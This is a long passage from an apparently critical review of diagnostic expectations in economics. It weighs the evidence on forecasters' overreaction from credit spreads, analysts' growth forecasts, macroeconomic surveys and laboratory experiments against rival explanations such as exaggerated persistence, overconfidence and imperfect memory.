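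Bianchi and colleagues use this mechanism to explain how the American economy responded to unexpected interest-rate cuts between 1969 and 2006. They estimate that consumption and hours worked peaked about ten quarters after a cut, then fell below normal, reaching their lowest point five or six years after the cut. Their model reproduces this pattern when people compare the news mainly with what they expected about six quarters earlier, with some weight on expectations between three and ten quarters old. The estimated θ is 1.97, but it falls to zero if people can compare the news only with what they expected one quarter earlier, and the model then behaves exactly like its rational counterpart. Singh questions whether 120 quarters of data can reliably show effects more than 20 quarters after a cut, which is a serious doubt because the lowest point of the bust comes that late.

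L'Huillier and colleagues use only the one-period comparison, which avoids the consistency problem. They still find that diagnostic expectations fit American data better than rational ones. Their model has to explain post-war business cycles and consensus forecasts together, with many kinds of shock, whereas Bianchi and colleagues match the response to one kind of shock. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't settle which lag is right.

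L'Huillier and colleagues find that diagnostic expectations increase fluctuations in output when prices are slow to adjust, but reduce them in a simple model without such frictions. With slow-moving prices, a fall in supply can also cause a shortage of demand, because people overestimate the damage to come and cut their spending sharply. Temporary government spending can raise output by more than the amount spent if θ is larger than the coefficient on the central bank's response to inflation. If the extra spending is persistent, people overestimate how much is still to come and may cut their own consumption enough to cancel the gain.

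### How much uncertainty the news leaves

The comparison has a spread as well as an average, and in *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations* Bianchi and colleagues use the spread that people faced at the earlier date. Let R be the variance of the outcome after the news divided by its variance before. Then

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + [θR ÷ (1 + θ(1 − R))] × news,

and the believed variance is the true variance divided by 1 + θ(1 − R).

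| R, with θ = 1 | Excess forecast, as a multiple of the news | Believed variance, as a multiple of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

In the original model, people overreact in full as long as any uncertainty remains, and not at all once it is gone. The smooth version removes this jump by making people overreact less when news settles most of a question, which seems a clear improvement. It also covers news that makes the future less certain, such as the failure of a large bank. R is then above one, and people overreact more strongly and overestimate the uncertainty. The formula stops working when R reaches (1 + θ) ÷ θ, or 2 when θ is 1, because the believed variance becomes infinite. R might well reach this limit in a severe crisis, and Bianchi and colleagues suggest capping the distortion in that case.

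In the original model with a one-period comparison, the excess is θ times the news, whatever the persistence. In the smooth version, the multiple falls as persistence rises, because today's value then resolves more of the uncertainty about tomorrow's. With θ = 1, it is 0.76 when persistence is 0.4 and 0.44 when persistence is 0.8. Researchers could compare forecasts of more and less persistent quantities to see which version fits.

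Bianchi and colleagues point out that their version adds no free parameter, since R follows from the process that people are forecasting. This is true of the formula, but their explanation of why people overreact only to weak signals also requires noisy attention. People then overreact to a signal only if the variance of its noise is greater than the variance of the attention noise divided by θ, so a researcher who can choose the variance of the attention noise can put this threshold anywhere.

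In their business-cycle model, recessions increase uncertainty about productivity in individual parts of the economy, so people overreact more to bad news than to good. Output therefore falls further in recessions than it rises in booms, and people perceive uncertainty rising more than three times as much as it really does. The model also implies that redistribution could stabilise the economy by reducing individuals' risks.

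### Can the comparison explain anything?

Frydman and Frydman object to using one formula in every setting. Allowing the comparison to vary partly answers this objection, but it may also let researchers fit any pattern of errors by choosing a new comparison for each dataset.

For a quantity that beliefs do not affect, this is too strong. Suppose that people compare the current outlook with any weighted average of past rational forecasts. Some time after a shock, the excess in their forecast is

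θ × (remaining effect of the shock) × (weight on forecasts older than the shock).

The weight is 100% when the shock arrives and can only fall afterwards. The choice of comparison therefore determines how quickly an overreaction fades, but it cannot turn an overreaction into an underreaction or make it grow relative to the shock's remaining effect. Forecasts that showed either pattern would count against the model, whatever the lag.

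Other assumptions allow a wider range of patterns. People who compare news with their own past forecasts can alternate between optimism and pessimism, and feedback from beliefs to outcomes can produce repeated booms and busts. L’Huillier and colleagues show that diagnostic expectations combined with unclear information about future income can produce underreaction at first and overreaction later. Each of these assumptions may be realistic, but a model that includes all of them would be hard to refute.

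Defenders can reply that researchers can infer the comparison from surveys. In the simple case, the size of the error just after a shock identifies θ, and the speed at which the error fades identifies the lag. This is harder in practice because new shocks arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, and the researcher must also know how persistent the forecast quantity really is. The lag estimates of four, six and eleven quarters come from different settings, and the theory does not explain why they differ.

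A more demanding test is to estimate the model on one kind of data and use it unchanged on another. Bianchi and colleagues did something like this when they fitted their business-cycle model without survey forecasts of inflation and growth, then compared it with those forecasts. Their model's typical error was 0.25, against 0.29 for the rational model, an encouraging but modest improvement. In *Real Credit Cycles* (2024), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues estimated θ, the strength of overreaction, from American firms' earnings forecasts before putting it into a model of credit. The model produced realistic credit cycles and needed only moderate bad shocks to match the rise in credit spreads in 2007–09. Estimating θ this way limits the freedom to choose it, but the lag still needs separate evidence.

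Experimenters can also set the comparison themselves. Bordalo and colleagues did this in the T-shirt experiment by changing only the boys' shirts, though the comparison there was not an earlier outlook. For forecasts, an experimenter could show all participants the same series and remind some of the outlook one period ago and others of the one four periods ago. If the reminders set the comparison, both groups should make the same forecast just after good news, and the group reminded of the older outlook should stay optimistic longer.

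## How large the overreaction is in financial forecasts

Many survey findings that forecasters overreact fit both diagnostic expectations and a simpler explanation, exaggerated persistence. This is the belief that good and bad conditions last longer than they do, and it also makes people too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad times.

### Credit spreads

The 2017 paper on credit cycles begins with forecasts of the credit spread, measured as the yield on medium-grade (Baa) corporate bonds minus the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds. The forecasts come from Blue Chip Financial Forecasts, a monthly survey of about 40 panelists at major financial institutions. Bordalo and colleagues took the consensus forecast in each of the 64 quarters from 1999 to 2014. They measured how closely the past year's spread predicted both the next year's actual spread and the forecast of it.

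When the current spread was one percentage point higher, the next year's spread was on average 0.39 points higher, but forecasters expected it to be 0.65 points higher. The regressions imply the following averages, in percentage points.

| Current spread | Forecast for next year | Actual spread next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.16 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 3.46 | 3.19 |

Forecasters therefore expected too little risk when spreads were low, as in 2005–08, and too much when spreads were high. But the evidence for this is limited. The paper labels the bracketed figures under its coefficients as standard errors, but some are negative, so they must be t-statistics. If so, the coefficient of 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.23, and its 95% range includes 0.65. The gap between the two coefficients, 0.26, is just large enough to be statistically significant. The 64 quarters also include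 only two episodes of low spreads and two of high ones. Bordalo and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a stringent test of rational expectations.

They nevertheless use the regressions to estimate θ roughly, at 0.91, and advise caution about the figure. If the gap of 0.26 were one standard error smaller or larger, their formula would give a θ of about 0.4 or 1.8.

Exaggerated persistence explains these regressions equally well, since someone who thought the spread's persistence was 0.65 when it was 0.39 would make the same forecasts. In *Real Credit Cycles*, Bordalo and colleagues note that if people compare the news with information from the very distant past, diagnostic expectations become exaggerated persistence, and the believed persistence is 1 + θ times the true one. The credit-spread figures then imply a θ of 0.67, since 0.39 × 1.67 = 0.65. The same two coefficients give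 a θ of 0.91 or 0.67, depending on what people are assumed to compare the news with.

The 2017 paper suggests that the volatility of spreads could separate the explanations. If people only exaggerated persistence, the current state of the economy would explain every movement in spreads, whereas diagnostic lenders also respond to the latest change in that state. However, with the paper's own estimates of θ and persistence, its formula implies that the current state still explains 92% of the variation. Research cited in the paper finds that measures such as default rates and business conditions leave up to 75% of the volatility in spreads unexplained, so most of that unexplained volatility must have some cause other than lenders' response to the latest change.

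### Analysts' forecasts of company growth

Stock analysts provide a much larger sample. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2019) used analysts' forecasts of how fast each company's earnings per share would grow over the next three to five years. For each December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted American companies into ten groups by the average forecast. Analysts expected earnings to grow 4% a year in the bottom group and 38% in the top one.

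Over the following year, shares in the top group returned 3% on average and those in the bottom group 15%. Rafael La Porta, one of the paper's authors, had found the same pattern in 1996 with a shorter sample. Earnings in the top group had risen by 56% in the three years before the sorting, but growth then slowed and analysts lowered their forecasts. In the bottom group, earnings had fallen by 8% and then recovered.

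The top group's shares moved more with the market and did worse in downturns, so unusual safety does not seem to explain their low returns. The gap in returns remains after standard adjustments for company size and valuation, but it is no longer statistically significant after a further adjustment for profitability, or for the tendency of shares that move less with the market to do well. Bordalo and colleagues reply that such adjustments don't necessarily measure risk. Any theory in which investors expect too much of fast-growing companies would predict low returns on popular shares, so these returns are not evidence for diagnostic expectations in particular.

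The paper therefore tests the kernel of truth directly. In the model, analysts can't observe a company's underlying growth, so they infer it from noisy earnings. Strong earnings make it more likely that the company is a future Google, and this outcome comes to mind too easily. Analysts should then be right that exceptional growers are more common among the companies they favour, but overestimate how common they are. Bordalo and colleagues find both, though they have to infer analysts' beliefs about exceptional growers from their forecasts, which give a growth rate and not the probability of each outcome.

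This result is evidence against theories in which optimism is unrelated to a company's prospects, but not against exaggerated persistence, in which analysts overestimate how long growth lasts. If strong past growth is a real but weak sign of exceptional future growth, analysts who make this mistake will also expect to find future Googles among fast-growing companies, where they are in fact more common, but will expect too many of them.

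The gap in returns is wider among companies whose fundamentals are more persistent, as diagnostic expectations predict, because diagnostic forecasters make larger errors when shocks last. If forecasters instead assumed the same high persistence for every company, their errors would be smaller at these companies. The gap is also wider among companies with more volatile fundamentals, but this doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, since larger shocks produce larger errors under both.

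Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ by simulating the model and choosing the values that best reproduced the behaviour of earnings and the relation between forecast revisions and later errors. They concluded that analysts react about twice as much as they should and compare the news with what they knew about three years earlier. The estimation didn't use share returns, yet the fitted model predicted the gap in returns reasonably well. The model doesn't explain why the errors are larger for companies that analysts favour than for those they are pessimistic about.

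### Individual forecasters and the consensus

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) studied 22 series of forecasts from Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, each with about 40 participants at a time. The series cover economic growth, inflation, interest rates and other quantities about a year ahead. For each series, the paper applied the test based on revisions to individual forecasters and then to the consensus. In the table, −0.22 means that after a forecaster raises a forecast by one point, the outcome falls short of the new forecast by 0.22 points on average.

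| Quantity | Individual forecasters | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GDP before adjusting for inflation | −0.22 | +0.56 |
| Housing starts | −0.23 | +0.40 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Federal government spending | −0.59 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.34 | +0.82 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | +0.27 | +0.60 |

Individuals overreacted in 14 of the 22 series, and the overreaction was statistically significant at the 5% level in eight. The consensus underreacted in 17 series, significantly in nine.

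A consensus can underreact even when every forecaster in it overreacts, because each has different information. Suppose good news will raise next year's growth by one point, but each forecaster sees only a very noisy private estimate of this effect. Because of the noise, a rational forecaster raises the forecast by only 0.4 points for each point in the estimate. A diagnostic forecaster with θ = 0.5 raises it by 0.6. A diagnostic forecaster whose estimate is 3 points therefore raises the forecast by 1.8 points when only 1.2 is justified, and will on average be disappointed. Across many such forecasters the noise cancels out, so the average estimate is 1 point and the consensus rises by 0.6 points, less than the one-point rise in growth.

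When all forecasters see the same news, there is less private noise to cancel out, so the consensus can overreact too. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that this is why the consensus is less sluggish for long-term interest rates, since market prices give all forecasters the same information. It may also explain why the consensus overreacts for company growth, since analysts all read the same earnings reports. This consensus overreaction helps rule out the alternative that forecasters merely trust their private information too much. Such overconfidence could explain why individuals overreact while the consensus is sluggish, but not why the consensus itself overreacts.

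Random error could also make individuals appear to overreact. If a forecaster mistakenly enters a number that is too high, the revision is too large and the outcome falls short of the forecast. Such errors cancel out in the consensus, so they would produce the pattern in the table. To check for this, Bordalo and colleagues tested whether revisions to forecasts for one quarter predicted errors in forecasts for another, and still found overreaction. This test accounts for isolated mistakes, but not for a forecaster who becomes more hopeful for no good reason and raises every forecast at once.

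The positive individual coefficients are a problem for the model, which requires θ to be zero or more and so can't produce underreaction by individuals. Bordalo and colleagues also cite Bouchaud and others, who found that stock analysts underreact when they forecast earnings one year ahead. Yet analysts seem to overreact when they forecast growth over three to five years. Bordalo and colleagues think differences in persistence and uncertainty may explain part of this contrast, but say the model may also need a separate cause of underreaction.

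### Company managers

*Real Credit Cycles* uses the profit forecasts that managers of American companies publish with their annual results. In 9,666 annual observations from 1999 to 2018, an investment rate 23 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was followed by profits about 11 percentage points further below forecast, measured as a share of the company's physical assets.

This result contradicts rational expectations, but it isn't clear that the managers were overreacting to news. A manager who becomes too optimistic for any reason will invest more and then be disappointed. Past profits are a better measure of news, but their effect is weaker. Profits one standard deviation higher were followed by a shortfall of only about 4.5 points, and the estimate is barely significant.

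Bordalo and colleagues then built a model in which companies borrow and invest, and in which both managers and lenders have diagnostic expectations. They chose θ and nine other parameters to match sixteen statistics on profits, investment, debt, credit spreads, defaults and economic growth. Only three of the sixteen involve forecast errors, so the resulting θ of 0.91 reflects the model's fit to the other thirteen as well as what managers believe. The fitted model also overstates the covariance between changes in managers' forecast errors and earlier changes in investment (0.005 in the model, 0.003 in the data) and debt (0.008 in the model, 0.004 in the data).

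The model reproduces some facts the researchers did not use to fit it. The average credit spread varies over time by about one percentage point in the data and in the diagnostic model, but only about 0.1 points in the rational version. Exaggerated persistence does poorly because, to match the managers' errors, people would have to believe that the effects of a productivity shock grow over time instead of fading, and the model then has no stable solution.

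### Comparing the estimates of θ

The last column of the table is 1 + θ.

| Forecasters | What researchers fitted θ to | θ | Reaction as a multiple of the rational one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip consensus, credit spreads | Two regression coefficients | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| Stock analysts, long-term growth | Behaviour of earnings; link between revisions and errors | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Macroeconomic forecasters | Size of errors and revisions in each series | 0.59 (average) | 1.6 |
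| Macroeconomic forecasters | Link between revisions and errors in each series | 0.42 (average) | 1.4 |
| Macroeconomic forecasters | The same link, with one θ for all series | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Company managers | Sixteen statistics on companies and the economy | 0.91 | 1.9 |

In their 2022 review, Bordalo and colleagues write that several studies find a reaction "about twice what would be warranted". This fairly describes the estimates for credit spreads, stock analysts and managers. But they cite the macroeconomic study for this claim, and its estimate of the reaction is about one and a half times the rational level.

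Even one and a half may be too high for macroeconomic forecasts. The average of 0.42 depends heavily on federal government spending, for which the estimated θ is 5.46, with a 95% range from −3.38 to 27.85. The average of the other 21 series is about 0.15, and the median of all 22 is 0.19. The method based on the size of errors and revisions gives higher values, but it doesn't allow θ to be negative. For unemployment it gives a θ of 0.30, while the method based on revisions and errors gives −0.28. These opposite signs suggest that at least one method is measuring something other than overreaction.

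The three estimates of θ near 0.9 don't all imply equally persistent errors. In the fitted models, stock analysts exaggerate each piece of news for about three years and managers for only one, so analysts' errors last much longer at the same θ. The managers' estimate is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.5 to 1.3, so it is compatible with the estimate of 0.5 for macroeconomic forecasters.

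Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer co-wrote all the studies in the table, so independent estimates would be valuable. *Real Credit Cycles* mentions one by Carolin Pflueger and others, who obtained a θ of about 1 from measures of perceived risk based on share prices. The business-cycle model of Bianchi and colleagues gave 1.97, using an older point of comparison. The estimate for managers comes from a 2024 draft of *Real Credit Cycles*. Bordalo and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2026, and other researchers can check its results with the files in Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), *Data and Code for: Real Credit Cycles*.

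### Testing the model's own predictions

The macroeconomic study also tests predictions about how overreaction should differ between series. For individual forecasters, the model predicts that the coefficient of errors on revisions equals

−θ(1 + θ) ÷ [(1 + θ)² + θ²b²],

where b is persistence. A higher b brings the coefficient closer to zero. Bordalo and colleagues find this pattern, with a correlation of 0.49 between persistence and the coefficient across the 22 series.

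The correlation is weaker support for diagnostic expectations than it appears, because persistence has only a tiny effect in the formula. With θ = 0.5, the predicted coefficient moves only from −0.31 to −0.30 as persistence rises from 0.8 to 1, which is nearly the whole range of persistence in the data. The measured coefficients run from −0.59 to +0.34, so something other than persistence must account for most of the differences, unless θ varies a great deal between series. If forecasters instead exaggerate persistence, the relation should be in the same direction but stronger, because someone who assumes that every series is highly persistent is most wrong about those that are not.

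The most informative test uses series that build up for a while and then reverse. In such a series, the value three quarters from now depends positively on the value one quarter before it and negatively on the value two quarters before it:

value in quarter 3 = c × value in quarter 2 − d × value in quarter 1 + shock,

where c and d are positive. If forecasters learn that quarter 2 will be stronger than they thought, they should raise their forecast for quarter 3. If they learn that quarter 1 will be stronger, with no change in the outlook for quarter 2, they should lower it, because a reversal is now more likely.

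Diagnostic forecasters exaggerate both effects, so they should be too optimistic about quarter 3 after raising their forecast for quarter 2, and too pessimistic about it after raising their forecast for quarter 1. Bordalo and colleagues find both errors in the large majority of the series that behave this way. When they separate the two effects, they also find overreaction for unemployment and short-term interest rates, where the simpler test had shown underreaction.

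Exaggerated persistence doesn't explain the excessive pessimism, because people who expect conditions to last should underestimate reversals. Random increases in optimism about every quarter don't explain it either, because they would lead only to disappointment. The excessive pessimism is therefore the best evidence in these studies that forecasters exaggerate real patterns, including those that call for a lower forecast. This evidence comes only from macroeconomic forecasts, where the estimates of θ are smallest.

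## Other explanations of overreaction

Several theories besides diagnostic expectations predict that people revise their beliefs too far, and most of them would produce the negative relation between revisions and later errors that researchers usually look for. To choose between the theories, researchers need cases in which the theories make different predictions.

### Extrapolation and exaggerated persistence

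In models of mechanical extrapolation, people project recent changes forward with a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.5, a $10 million rise in profit leads them to forecast a further rise of $5 million, whether the first rise came from a popular new product or a one-off tax refund. A diagnostic forecaster treats these cases differently, because the refund contains no news about next year's profit. In the macroeconomic series that build up and then reverse, Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters exaggerated the reversals. This favours the diagnostic model, because a fixed positive weight on recent growth would have made the forecasters too optimistic.

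Exaggerated persistence is harder to rule out. In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, George-Marios Angeletos, Zhen Huo and Karthik Sastry combine it with slow learning. They found that average forecasts reacted too little at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle, and too much later. In their explanation, each forecaster receives different noisy information, so the consensus takes time to recognise a shock. By then the shock is fading, but forecasters expect it to last.

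Suppose a shock of +1 arrives in period 1, true persistence is 0.8, and each period the average forecaster closes half the gap between the value she expected and the actual value. The table shows the consensus forecast for the next period divided by the forecast of someone who saw the shock immediately and knew its persistence.

| Period | Slow learning only | Believed persistence of 0.9 | Diagnostic, θ = 0.5, comparison one period old | Diagnostic, θ = 0.5, comparison four periods old |
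|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 1.20 |

The diagnostic consensus approaches the correct level but never passes it when the comparison is one period old. A larger θ could put the consensus above that level from the start, but it still wouldn't cross over. When the comparison is four periods old, the consensus goes from too low to too high. An older comparison can make an overreaction grow if people learn about a shock gradually, though not if they see it at once. The evidence from Angeletos, Huo and Sastry therefore counts against the simplest diagnostic model but not every version. The two explanations differ again later on, because the diagnostic excess eventually disappears, while people who believe in a persistence of 0.9 keep expecting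 about 29% more than the shock's remaining effect.

### Overconfidence

Overconfident people follow Bayes' rule but think their information is more precise than it is. Bizzarri and d'Arienzo (2024) point out in *The social value of overreaction to information* that an overconfident forecast must lie between the earlier forecast and the new information, while a diagnostic one can go beyond both. In the earlier example of a noisy estimate of 3 points, a diagnostic forecaster with θ = 0.5 raised the forecast by 1.8 points when only 1.2 was justified. An overconfident forecaster who gave the estimate a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4 would make the same forecast, so we couldn't tell the two apart. If θ were 2, the diagnostic forecaster would raise the forecast by 3.6 points, more than the 3-point maximum possible under overconfidence.

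At θ = 0.5, a diagnostic forecast goes beyond the estimate only if the correct weight on the estimate is above two-thirds. Precise information therefore provides the best test. If everyone knows a fact exactly, overconfidence about it causes no error, but a diagnostic forecaster still exaggerates what it implies. The consensus forecast of company growth overreacts, which suggests diagnostic expectations. This evidence isn't conclusive, because earnings are a noisy guide to a company's underlying growth and analysts could be overconfident about how much the reports reveal.

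Bizzarri and d'Arienzo also write that overconfidence can't explain predictable forecast errors. This seems wrong, because the overconfident forecaster's forecast in the example will be 0.6 points too high on average after such an estimate, and anyone who knew the true precision could predict that error. Bizzarri and d'Arienzo let θ go as low as −1 to cover underreaction, which some studies find at short horizons. This makes the equation more flexible, but a negative θ means that people neglect representative outcomes, which is the opposite of what the psychology implies.

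### Imperfect memory

Hassan Afrouzi and others ran forecasting experiments in which they controlled how the series behaved and what participants knew about it. *Overreaction and Working Memory* reports that participants overreacted to the latest observation, most strongly when shocks faded quickly and when the forecast was for a more distant period. The paper's explanation is that people make imperfect use of past data. They can see the latest value but must judge from memory what is normal for the series, and their judgment shifts towards that value.

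A simple version has the forecaster combine the two:

forecast = bʰ × latest value + (1 − bʰ) × believed average,

where b is persistence and h is the number of periods ahead. If the believed average moves a fraction w of the way to the latest value, the forecast is too high by w × (1 − bʰ) when the latest value is one unit above the true average. The table compares this with the diagnostic excess after a single shock of +1.

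| Persistence | Periods ahead | Diagnostic excess, θ = 0.5 | Memory excess, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The experimental pattern matches the last column. Dividing the diagnostic excess by the news would make it constant, but this doesn't help when persistence is zero, because there is no news to exaggerate. Defenders can reply that people in the diagnostic model know how the series behaves, whereas participants had to work this out. That reply is fair for professional forecasters.

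Rava Azeredo da Silveira, Yeji Sung and Michael Woodford developed a related theory, in which people store the most useful summary of the past that their limited memory allows. They give recent news too much weight because their memory of everything older is imprecise. The theory also implies that people who have seen the same data will give randomly different forecasts, and that long experience will not remove the errors. The basic diagnostic formula has no such randomness, though one could add it.

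### Weak and strong evidence

In the yes-or-no version of diagnostic expectations, people raise the likelihood ratio to the power 1 + θ. A constant θ therefore implies that they exaggerate a faint rumour and a signed confession by the same factor. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue instead that people, on average, infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. Their explanation is that people usually know which direction news points but have only a rough idea of its strength. A voter, for example, knows that a good poll helps a candidate, but not by how many percentage points. Someone this unsure sensibly shades her estimate towards the strength of a typical piece of news, which makes the estimate too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence.

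Augenblick and colleagues measure strength, S, as the absolute value of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so S is zero for useless evidence. With some assumptions about how strengths and people's errors are distributed, the average perceived strength is

k × S^β, with β between zero and one.

Here k sets the general level of the reaction, and β is the variance of true strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of people's errors in judging them. As people's estimates become more precise, β approaches one and the bias disappears. Dividing perceived by true strength gives the weight k × S^(β − 1), which falls as S rises, whereas the diagnostic weight is 1 + θ at every strength.

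In their first experiment, 500 people saw a green deck and a purple deck, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability of each deck. If 55% of the green cards and 45% of the purple ones are spades, a spade raises the probability of the green deck from 50% to 55%. Each participant did this 12 times. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest card should move the probability to 50.5%, and the strongest should move it to about 95%. Decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, to make the proportions hard to calculate.

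The estimates were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. The table compares the beliefs these imply with those of a diagnostic forecaster.

| Correct probability | Fitted to participants | Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | Weight on the evidence, participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 1.90 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 1.29 |
| 64% | 64% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 76% | 89% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 88% | 99% | 0.68 |

People overreacted to evidence that should have moved their belief to less than about 64% and underreacted to stronger evidence. Earlier psychologists had mostly missed the overreaction because they rarely used such weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of 21 papers with more than 500 experimental treatments. When participants in those papers received only one signal of this symmetrical kind, it was always strong enough to take a rational person's belief to at least 60%.

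A dislike of saying "50%" doesn't explain the overreaction, because 96% of answers were exactly 50% when the two decks were identical. The bias was stronger in participants who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it weakened with practice. This fits the theory, which predicts that the bias depends on how precisely people sense the strength of evidence. A follow-up with another 500 people, using starting probabilities of 25%, 33% or 50%, found the same pattern, with a switch at 68%. Participants gave the starting probability 0.94 times its correct weight, so base-rate neglect was too small to explain the overreaction.

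Problems about decks of 1,665 cards resemble a mathematics exam and leave participants little to remember. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot, and compared the answers with estimates from past games. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence than an early one. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times their correct weight, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. Because fans had to rely on what they remembered about basketball, a constant θ is harder to defend against this experiment than against the card decks.

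Markets offer a test with more money at stake, but nobody knows the rational forecast there. The researchers instead use the fact that rational beliefs should move only when people learn something. If p is the believed probability of an event and p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, then for rational beliefs the average squared change in p must equal the average fall in uncertainty. For example, suppose a rational person at 25% will move to either 40% or 10%, with equal chances. The squared change is 0.0225 in both cases, and uncertainty also falls by 0.0225 on average, from 0.1875 to 0.165. A diagnostic person with θ = 1 would move to 57% or 4%. Her average squared change would be 0.075, but her uncertainty would fall by only 0.048 on average.

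Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to prices from about 260,000 sporting events and to more than 4 million prices of options on the American stock market from 1996 to 2018. An option's price implies a probability that the market will end in a certain range on a given date. Today's news is usually weak evidence about the market's level in three months but strong evidence about its level tomorrow. Far from the final date, the implied probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. In roughly the last ten trading days, uncertainty fell by more than the probabilities moved. Many of the sports showed the same pattern. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, but adjusting for this in many ways made almost no difference. The study's main weakness is that it uses the time remaining as a proxy for the strength of the news.

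This theory may also explain the forecasting experiments. More persistent shocks are stronger evidence about the future, so people who misjudge the strength of evidence should overreact to fleeting shocks and underreact to lasting ones. Augenblick and colleagues note that in laboratory and survey studies, overreaction falls as persistence rises, and in many cases turns into underreaction. They suggest a similar account of share prices, in which investors underreact to an earnings report because it is strong evidence about the near future, but overreact to a run of good reports because even a run is weak evidence about the long term. They did not test this account of share prices directly.

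The bias can also affect which information people seek. In an earlier draft, Augenblick and colleagues report that most participants paid for at least one card even when it could move their belief only from 50% to 55%, which was not worth the price. When a card could move their belief to 73%, buying three was best, but 81% bought fewer.

Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show in *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) that people who underreact to news are harder for a bookmaker to exploit than people who overreact. Suppose good news should raise the probability of an event from 50% to 60%, but someone thinks it is now 70%. A bookmaker can offer her a ticket that costs 65 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. She buys it only after good news, loses 5 cents on average, and would lose more on a bigger bet. Now suppose she underreacts, and bad news that should lower her estimate to 40% lowers it only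 to 45%. She will overpay for the ticket at 43 cents, but she would also buy it after good news, when it is worth 60 cents, so a bookmaker who doesn't know which news she received can't profit from her. This might explain why underreaction is common in experiments, but people still overreact to weak evidence, where the same bookmaker could exploit them.

These results don't necessarily apply to forecasts. In *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), Fan, Liang and Peng gave people the same evidence and asked two kinds of question. Participants underreacted when judging an underlying state, such as whether a firm is good, and overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. The explanation is that people use different shortcuts for the two questions, depending on which of the available numbers resembles the kind of answer they have to give. Someone asked for next month's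 revenue might simply repeat this month's figure, but they can't use that figure as the probability that the firm is good. Diagnostic expectations are mainly a theory of forecasts, so this result weakens the case against them based on card decks. The shortcuts are also another possible explanation of why forecasters overreact.

Signal strength may not fully explain overreaction, even in inference. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, propose that several features of evidence determine its strength. In their model, people who neglect one feature overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, while those who neglect several can become too sensitive to another feature and overreact to both weak and strong evidence. Their experiments support this model. A constant θ could then be a fair approximation in some settings, but researchers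 would need to identify those settings in advance.

### When there are many possible outcomes

In most experiments, people choose between two possibilities, while an investor has to consider a whole range. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, argue that this difference explains why experimenters usually find underreaction and survey researchers usually find overreaction. In their model, people first simplify the problem by concentrating on the outcomes most representative of the evidence, which causes overreaction. They then apply Bayes' rule imprecisely, which causes underreaction. The overall reaction depends on which effect is stronger.

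In their example, an asset is either good, with a 70% chance of a price rise each period, or bad, with a 30% chance. A more complicated version adds types with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely at first. In both versions, the expected chance of a rise starts at 50%. The price then rises, and the diagnostic formula with θ = 1 gives the following results for the expected chance of another rise.

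| | Correct | Diagnostic, θ = 1 | Reaction as a multiple of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of asset | 58% | 63.8% | 1.72 |
| Five kinds of asset | 54% | 57.4% | 1.85 |

If imprecise calculation then removed 45% of the movement, the person would underreact slightly with two kinds of asset and overreact slightly with five. The difference is small with θ fixed, so a large effect of complexity would require θ to rise when people have more to think about.

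The experiments used bags of coloured balls, with two to 11 possible bags. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but most overreacted when there were three, whatever mixture of balls the bags contained. The overreaction grew steadily as the number of bags rose to 11. People also overreacted to surprising evidence and underreacted to evidence for what they already thought likely. They updated in the wrong direction nearly three times as often after expected evidence as after surprising evidence, a pattern that also fits base-rate neglect.

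In the 2023 version of the paper, with 2,210 participants, Ba and colleagues compare how much of the predictable variation in beliefs each mechanism explains. Imprecise calculation alone explains all of it when there are two bags. When there are three or more, it explains only 36%, while the combined model explains 92%. Making the task demand more attention strengthened the effect of representativeness but did not change the imprecision.

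This is the most favourable evidence for diagnostic expectations among the studies of inference. The ratio rule predicts the wrong direction of error when there are two possibilities, but something like it seems necessary when there are three or more, as there nearly always are in real forecasts. However, θ is then no longer a constant, because it depends on how much else a person has to keep in mind.

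### Extreme events

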